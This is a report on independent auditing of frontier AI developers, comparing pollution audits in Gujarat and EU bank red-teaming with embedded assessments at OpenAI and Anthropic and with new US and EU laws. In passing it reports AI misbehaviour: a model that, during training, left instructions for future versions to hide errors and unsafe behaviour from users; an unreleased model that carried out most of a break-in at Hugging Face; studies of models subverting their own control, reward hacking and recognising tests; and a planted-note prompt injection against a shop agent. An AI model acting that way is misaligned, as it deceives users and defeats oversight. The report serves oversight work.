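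## Experiments and rules on auditor independence in other industries

Finding out how often evaluators soften their findings to keep a client's goodwill requires repeating their measurements and comparing the results. Economists have done this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, and have also tested whether auditors report more honestly when the factories they inspect no longer choose or pay them.

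### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a rule in Gujarat that, from 1996, required certain heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid an audit firm, which had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in the factory's smoke and waste water, and report the readings.

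As safeguards, the scheme required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and could revoke the certificate of a firm caught filing false reports. But factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. An auditor paid only 10,000 probably could not have taken all the readings.

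The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old rules. For the rest, the researchers changed four things. They assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeats. For each pollutant $p$, the error was

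$$\Delta_p = \frac{\text{auditor's reading} - \text{repeat reading}}{\text{standard deviation of repeat readings}}$$

and the researchers averaged the errors over nine pollution measures. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor will sometimes read higher than the second team and sometimes lower, and the differences will largely cancel out. An auditor who habitually reports low will end up with a clearly negative average. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

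Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported soot and dust levels between 75% and 100% of the legal limit at 73% of factories. If this cluster had arisen because factories aimed to stay just within the limit, the repeat readings would have shown it too. Only 19% of the repeats fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

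The pattern was similar across all the pollutants:

| | Auditors' readings within the limit | Repeat readings within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain this, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once in the second year, and those same firms reported fewer readings within the limit under the new rules. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of auditors' soot and dust readings under the new rules were just inside the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

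About six months after the last audits, a survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.40, so the reduction could be large or close to zero. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which may be due to chance.

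The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new rules cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the second team began to collude with the auditors.

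### Four changes at once

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered, because every factory under the new rules was subject to all of them. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. If the factory still chose its auditor, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with occasional checks. Without the checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings, or hand part of the money back to the factory.

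The evidence about the bonus is weaker because the bonus started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump under the old rules. But the researchers did not choose at random who got the bonus, so something else that changed at the new year could be responsible. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that paying AI evaluators from a common fund would work without the other changes.

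### Safeguards that leave the client in charge

In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. They cite two studies of credit ratings, which investors use to judge whether a borrower will repay. In one, a rating agency's team for monitoring existing ratings assessed complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team that brought in business, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. The other study compared ratings of the same companies by an agency the companies paid and an agency investors paid. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Neither study is an experiment, but both fit the suspicion that payment by the rated company biases ratings.

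Credit rating, like AI evaluation, is done by only a few organisations, so a good reputation ought to be worth protecting. Reputation may help to keep AI evaluators honest, but the evidence from credit ratings suggests that it is not enough.

After 2002, the United States put the auditors of public companies under a separate non-profit body, which decides who may audit, investigates complaints and sets fines. Three former heads of the financial regulator argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but the law did not require it, and companies kept hiring and paying their auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It also recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and use standard terms so that developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor. It says only that alternatives to developers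 paying their auditors urgently need to be explored.

Auditors misreported under Gujarat's old scheme even though it had certificates, a limit on repeat business and a penalty for false reports. An auditor of auditors would probably do more good by repeating some of the measurements itself, as the engineering colleges did, than by mainly reviewing paperwork.

### Threat-led tests in European finance

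Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), large financial firms hire their own testers, but a public authority oversees every stage. The tests closely follow TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for red-teaming financial firms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) gives the detailed rules, which cover systemically important banks, clearing houses, and the largest payment firms, insurers and trading venues, unless the authority decides a particular firm does not need a test.

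The act requires firms to have a test at least every three years, although the authority can change the interval (myctrl.tools, *Article 26.1*). Under the rule reproduced by Springlex (2022), banks that the EU classes as significant must always use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff but must bring in external testers for every third test, so nine years could pass between external tests. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal. The company that researches the likely attackers must always be external.

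The firm chooses its testers, but it cannot sign the contract if the authority thinks they don't meet the requirements. Except in unusual circumstances, an external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references from earlier work. The authority must also approve the scope, the research on likely attackers and the test plan. A bank that wanted to exclude its weakest system from the test would therefore have to persuade both the authority and its contractor.

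The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, whereas SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra. If the red team gets stuck, the few employees who know about the test can give it a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that it can test the next line of defence. Giving an AI evaluator a version of the model without filters serves the same purpose.

The red team reports within four weeks of the end of the attack. Its report goes to the firm's defenders and to the authority's test managers, who can ask for sensitive details to be left out. The defenders write their own account, and then the two sides replay the attack together. Finally, the firm sends the authority a summary and a repair plan. For each weakness, the plan must state the cause, the proposed repair, the expected completion date, the staff responsible and what could happen if the weakness isn't repaired.

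The firm's supervisor also receives the plan and can press the firm to make the repairs. However, the regulation's article on remediation does not require anyone to repeat the attack once the firm says the repairs are finished. The next test might be three years away and might cover other systems.

There is little evidence here on whether the rules make banks harder to break into. The European Commission based the 12-week minimum on experience with TIBER-EU but cites no figures on whether tested firms suffer fewer or smaller break-ins. The regulation came into force only in July 2025, so most firms will not yet have had a second test under it. Testers may not disclose results without permission, which makes sense for live banking systems but keeps outsiders from comparing tests.

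### What other regulators do with a finding

The Belfer Center study found a documented and proportionate company response to only 14% of serious outside findings about AI models. It also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that AI companies might respond more consistently if there were formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up.

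The European rules for banks cover most of this list well. Testers get access to live systems, and the firm must submit its repair plan within eight weeks of the authority accepting the test reports. The rules are weaker on verification, where AI evaluation could do better because rerunning an old attack on a new model is cheaper and safer than breaking into a working bank again. However, comparing industries can't show how much any one mechanism contributes, since industries differ in many other ways.

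### How far the comparison holds for AI

The two teams in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods, and compared the results with a numerical limit. A second evaluator could similarly rerun part of an AI evaluation if the first recorded the model version, the goals, the number of attempts allowed and the judge. This would expose invented results and might expose selective reporting, but it would not settle what counts as harm, since even published judges differ on that.

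Disagreement between evaluators would also be harder to interpret. If a second evaluator finds a jailbreak that the first one missed, the first may have been dishonest or less skilled. Paying evaluators to agree, as Gujarat's bonus did, could make the tests worse, because the easiest way for two evaluators to agree is to run the same well-known attacks.

Network testers can settle more of these matters in advance. A bank can list its critical functions and agree with the authority on targets for the red team, such as reaching a particular database. Both can then tell whether the team reached it. An authority approving the scope of a model test would have no complete list of harms, so it could check only that the test covered the known risks.

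Some questions about AI have exact answers, such as which orders the online shop's agent can read. An auditor could check whether a developer ran the tests it reported, how many attempts it allowed and whether it tested the version it released. Second checks like Gujarat's would be much better suited to these claims than to a judgement that a model is "safe". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* adds that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined. Someone would therefore have to repeat the checks when the model changes.

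Random assignment may also work less well in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms doing similar work. AI has only a few leading developers, and their evaluators specialise, so a lottery could send a biology group to test hacking skills. An outside body could instead choose among the evaluators qualified for each test. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to get to know a client, which seems right for AI too. An experiment would also be difficult with so few developers. With nine companies, one unusually cooperative company could determine the result, so researchers would do better to assign evaluators separately for each new model.

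According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, developers largely control what is evaluated, who evaluates it, who pays and what is published. Changing who pays would make evaluators that depend on fees more independent, but it would do less for METR, which depends on developers for access rather than fees. For METR, it would matter more that someone other than the developer chose the evaluator, because the developer could then no longer respond to criticism by inviting a friendlier group next time.

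Honest auditors had an effect in Gujarat partly because the regulator could use what they found. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator approved the changes and was part of the study team. In the year before the experiment, about one in ten of the factories that later filed audits had its power or water cut off at least once as a penalty. Even so, the factories that cleaned up were mainly those at greatest risk of such penalties. If nobody can impose a comparable penalty on an AI developer, the public would learn more about its models from more honest evaluations, but the models might not become safer.

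## Access from inside: pilots, contracts and legal duties

The auditors in Gujarat could take readings at a factory's chimney, but an AI evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show, which limits what even an honest evaluator can conclude.

### What each depth of access can establish

A tester with only the public interface can prove that a product fails, but usually can't explain why it resists an attack. If the shop's agent ignores a planted delivery note, the tester can't tell whether the model detected the trick, a filter removed the note or the shop had already flagged the account. The shop could also switch models without telling anyone. The public interface's great advantage is that nobody has to grant testers access.

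A tester who also has a version of the model without safeguards can measure how much the safeguards contribute. Suppose the unprotected agent follows 60 of 100 planted notes and the finished product follows only 3 of them. The safeguards stopped 57 of the 60 working attacks, or 95%. The tester now knows that the model is easy to fool and that the shop depends almost entirely on the safeguards. A tester who had only the unprotected version would overestimate the danger to customers.

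Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the pattern of activations that accompanies some state, such as recognising a test. They can then use it to check runs where the model wrote nothing about being tested. A probe can mislead if it has learned to detect something else that tends to occur alongside that state.

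Training data and records help explain why a model behaves as it does. With them, an evaluator can check whether the test questions were in the training data, or whether training rewarded the model for cheating. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions that OpenAI had earlier found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. An evaluator who received only the finished model could easily miss this.

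Evaluators can learn from staff and documents how a company acts on what it knows. OpenAI's systems raised an alert about its test agents two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and staff let the run continue. An evaluator who read the alert records and interviewed the people on call might have discovered that decision, which prompting a model would not have revealed.

### Four levels of assurance

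In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is. An audit at a high AAL could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. The paper describes this as the best of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for every developer of the most capable ("frontier") models. At AAL-2, the auditor examines the company as a whole, sees more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

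At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor relies even less on trust in the company. At AAL-4, the checking is continuous and the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper says neither level is feasible yet.

Suppose the shop claims to monitor everything its agents do. An auditor at the lowest level might read a description of the monitor and test it for a week. One with more access could compare the monitor's records with the agents' own logs. At the top level, an auditor would have to rule out deception by establishing that the logs are complete and that the shop runs no undisclosed agents. This is so hard because an auditor can't establish it by examining only the systems the shop has disclosed.

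The paper recommends that auditors examine whole companies because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer uses it. It also recommends that each finding expire automatically when the conditions it depends on change, for instance when the company gives its agent a new tool.

### The first embedded assessments

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a March 2026 pilot by METR as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

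Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days during the inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave them two days and later invited them back twice. They could not query the model involved or get infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

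METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

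The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the safeguards around OpenAI's internal agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had redacted. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

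OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified the repairs, so the public has only OpenAI's statement to rely on. Their findings also describe the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. Repeating the successful attacks on a second visit would have shown whether the repairs worked and whether the findings still applied to the expanded system.

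The two pilots are good evidence that one or two outsiders can find faults inside a well-funded company within three weeks. Each pilot covered only part of a company's internal systems, so the results are little help in estimating how many faults remain.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised outsiders "employee-like access". Within days, more than 100 people had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to all frontier developers. It asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, reveal the terms of their access, have no other significant business with the developers, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

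On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |
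| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a public report covering released models only |

OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring.

Apollo's part is much larger than the summer pilot. Two researchers for three weeks make six person-weeks, while six people for four months make about 100, if all of them work full time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. The agreement turns this into four claims for Apollo to test:

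1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Their reasoning about it would be detectable.

Stating the claims in advance lets everyone see what would prove them wrong. One confirmed attempt would refute the third claim, but confirming it is much harder. Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods, so a clean result would provide no direct evidence about other models or periods.

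UA.News reports that Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, records of training runs with the models' reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query versions saved during training. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, poses a security risk or would expose its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is hard for an outsider to check, because Apollo would have to judge OpenAI's reason for withholding a file without seeing the file.

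In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, thought these limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The limits do seem likely to prevent Apollo from showing definitively that no model has ever attempted subversion, though it could still show that one had if it found an attempt.

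Transluce, a non-profit that studies model behaviour, will review tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their unedited reasoning. Transluce staff can also read selected tests, many past transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a system is safe. They can request more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If other assessors did the same, readers could compare how open each developer had been.

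The assessors' financial positions differ. Like METR, Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing, devices and a temporary workspace for its pilot.

The company Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems fair, because the stated purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. The work may well make models safer, but it is closer to second-party than third-party evaluation.

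### How close this comes to an employee's access

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

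The list of approved employees matters because it may leave people out. An engineer who thinks a monitor doesn't work has little reason to approach an assessor if the company must first be told. OpenAI has written that outside assessors provide extra protection against self-confirmation. A company that picks the interviewees loses some of that protection, even if it acts in good faith, because it will tend to choose people who share its view of where the risks are.

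Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors examine. It also notes that, according to an OpenAI footnote, METR's scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. In that proposal, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

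The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. But the agreements let outsiders see things that no tester could see through a chat window, and Mowshowitz, one of the critics, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and worthwhile questions. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027. If the follow-up has the same limits, they will be harder to excuse as the limits of a pilot.

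Anthropic took a different route after its own pledge, partnering with Accenture, a large consulting firm, to create an evaluation practice, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. A firm that size can supply far more staff than a small non-profit, but it is also more likely to have other business with AI developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would rule out such business if it were significant. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for embedded evaluators, which commits their companies to very little.

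In September, before signing with OpenAI, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding might achieve little without enough access, enough resources and some influence over a developer's decisions. The November agreements provide much of the access and resources. An assessor's findings can reach OpenAI's leadership, but an adverse finding does not appear to trigger anything automatically, such as a pause in training.

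### Leaks and redactions

The Straits Times reports that companies worry an evaluator who has worked inside one developer could take its secrets to a rival. The worry is reasonable, because evaluators move between developers and an idea for training models more cheaply could be worth a lot of money. Companies may also fear that outsiders will find something improper that damages their reputation or exposes them to a lawsuit.

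Many of the usual protections against leaks need not affect what an evaluator reports. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests vetting the evaluator's staff, supervising them on site, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take out of the building and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. The paper notes that nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspections, so the problem of letting outsiders in is not unique to AI.

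Redaction is more difficult because it can protect a secret and weaken a criticism at the same time. Suppose Transluce found that one of OpenAI's tests misses a type of deception. The proof might be the test itself, which OpenAI would want to keep private. Without the proof, readers would have to take Transluce's word, which is still better than taking OpenAI's if they trust Transluce more.

Transluce's agreement gives it editorial control of its report. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can have intellectual property and other non-public information removed. Transluce may say publicly if the removals affected its conclusions, whereas METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions in the summer pilot. According to a statement by Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo has a right similar to Transluce's, and OpenAI cannot ask it to remove something simply because a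 finding is unfavourable.

Information from conversations with employees gets extra protection, and Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or persuade OpenAI to confirm it. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it gives OpenAI a say over evidence that exists only in people's memories. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

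A more serious restriction prevents Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unreleased model carried out most of the break-in at Hugging Face, so the public report will leave out the kind of model that has caused the most trouble. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee. The committee can press OpenAI's executives to act, but the public won't know whether the findings gave it reason to do so.

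*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a stricter arrangement. Assessments would run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would have to explain any denial of access and publish which recommendations it would adopt and when. Serious problems that the developer failed to fix would go first to its board and eventually to a government body, provided one was willing to receive them.

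### What the law requires

As of December 2026, most of the access described here depends on the developer's consent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* and *Key Institutional Considerations* cover the main rules on outside evaluation.

| Measure | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary to sign | Signatories ensure that qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models |
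| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large frontier developers have an independent audit every year, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | Verification organisations obtain state approval by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Companion to SB 813 | AI auditors register with the state by 2029 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, September 2026 | Signatories accept independent assessment of their safety controls |

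The EU's code comes closest to requiring the testing described in this report, because its safety chapter calls for outsiders to evaluate the models themselves. Their access must be deep enough for the evaluation, but the code does not otherwise specify how deep.

Illinois requires outside audits, but their purpose is to check whether a large developer has complied with one section of the law. That section requires the developer to publish a framework describing, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company could therefore pass the audit with a framework that promises little, as long as it had published the framework and met the section's other duties. Specific promises would make the audit more demanding, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

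California's two laws regulate the evaluators instead of the developers. Under SB 813, an organisation must show the state its expertise, independence and documented methods to qualify as an independent verification organisation. Developers do not have to hire one. State approval could still help a buyer, an insurer or a court decide which evaluations to take seriously. A later law could also make evaluation compulsory without first setting qualifications for evaluators.

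Other states have moved more cautiously. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five verification organisations, and Virginia has authorised a study of whether such organisations would be useful. The FRONTIER AI Act, which was introduced in Congress in July 2026 and has not become law, would go much further than any of these state laws. It would require large developers to be assessed every six months by a federally licensed organisation.

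Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord in September. Nobody can enforce it in court, but it may have had some effect, since ITPro reports that OpenAI presented its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access, and he worries that the company is retreating from that promise to the accord's looser wording.

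California's lawsuit against OpenAI could be another way to get the company's internal records. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in November 2026, accusing OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce documents and make employees testify, including those who aren't on any assessor's approved list. But a lawsuit can take years, so evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew in June 2026 could emerge long after the company has replaced the models involved.
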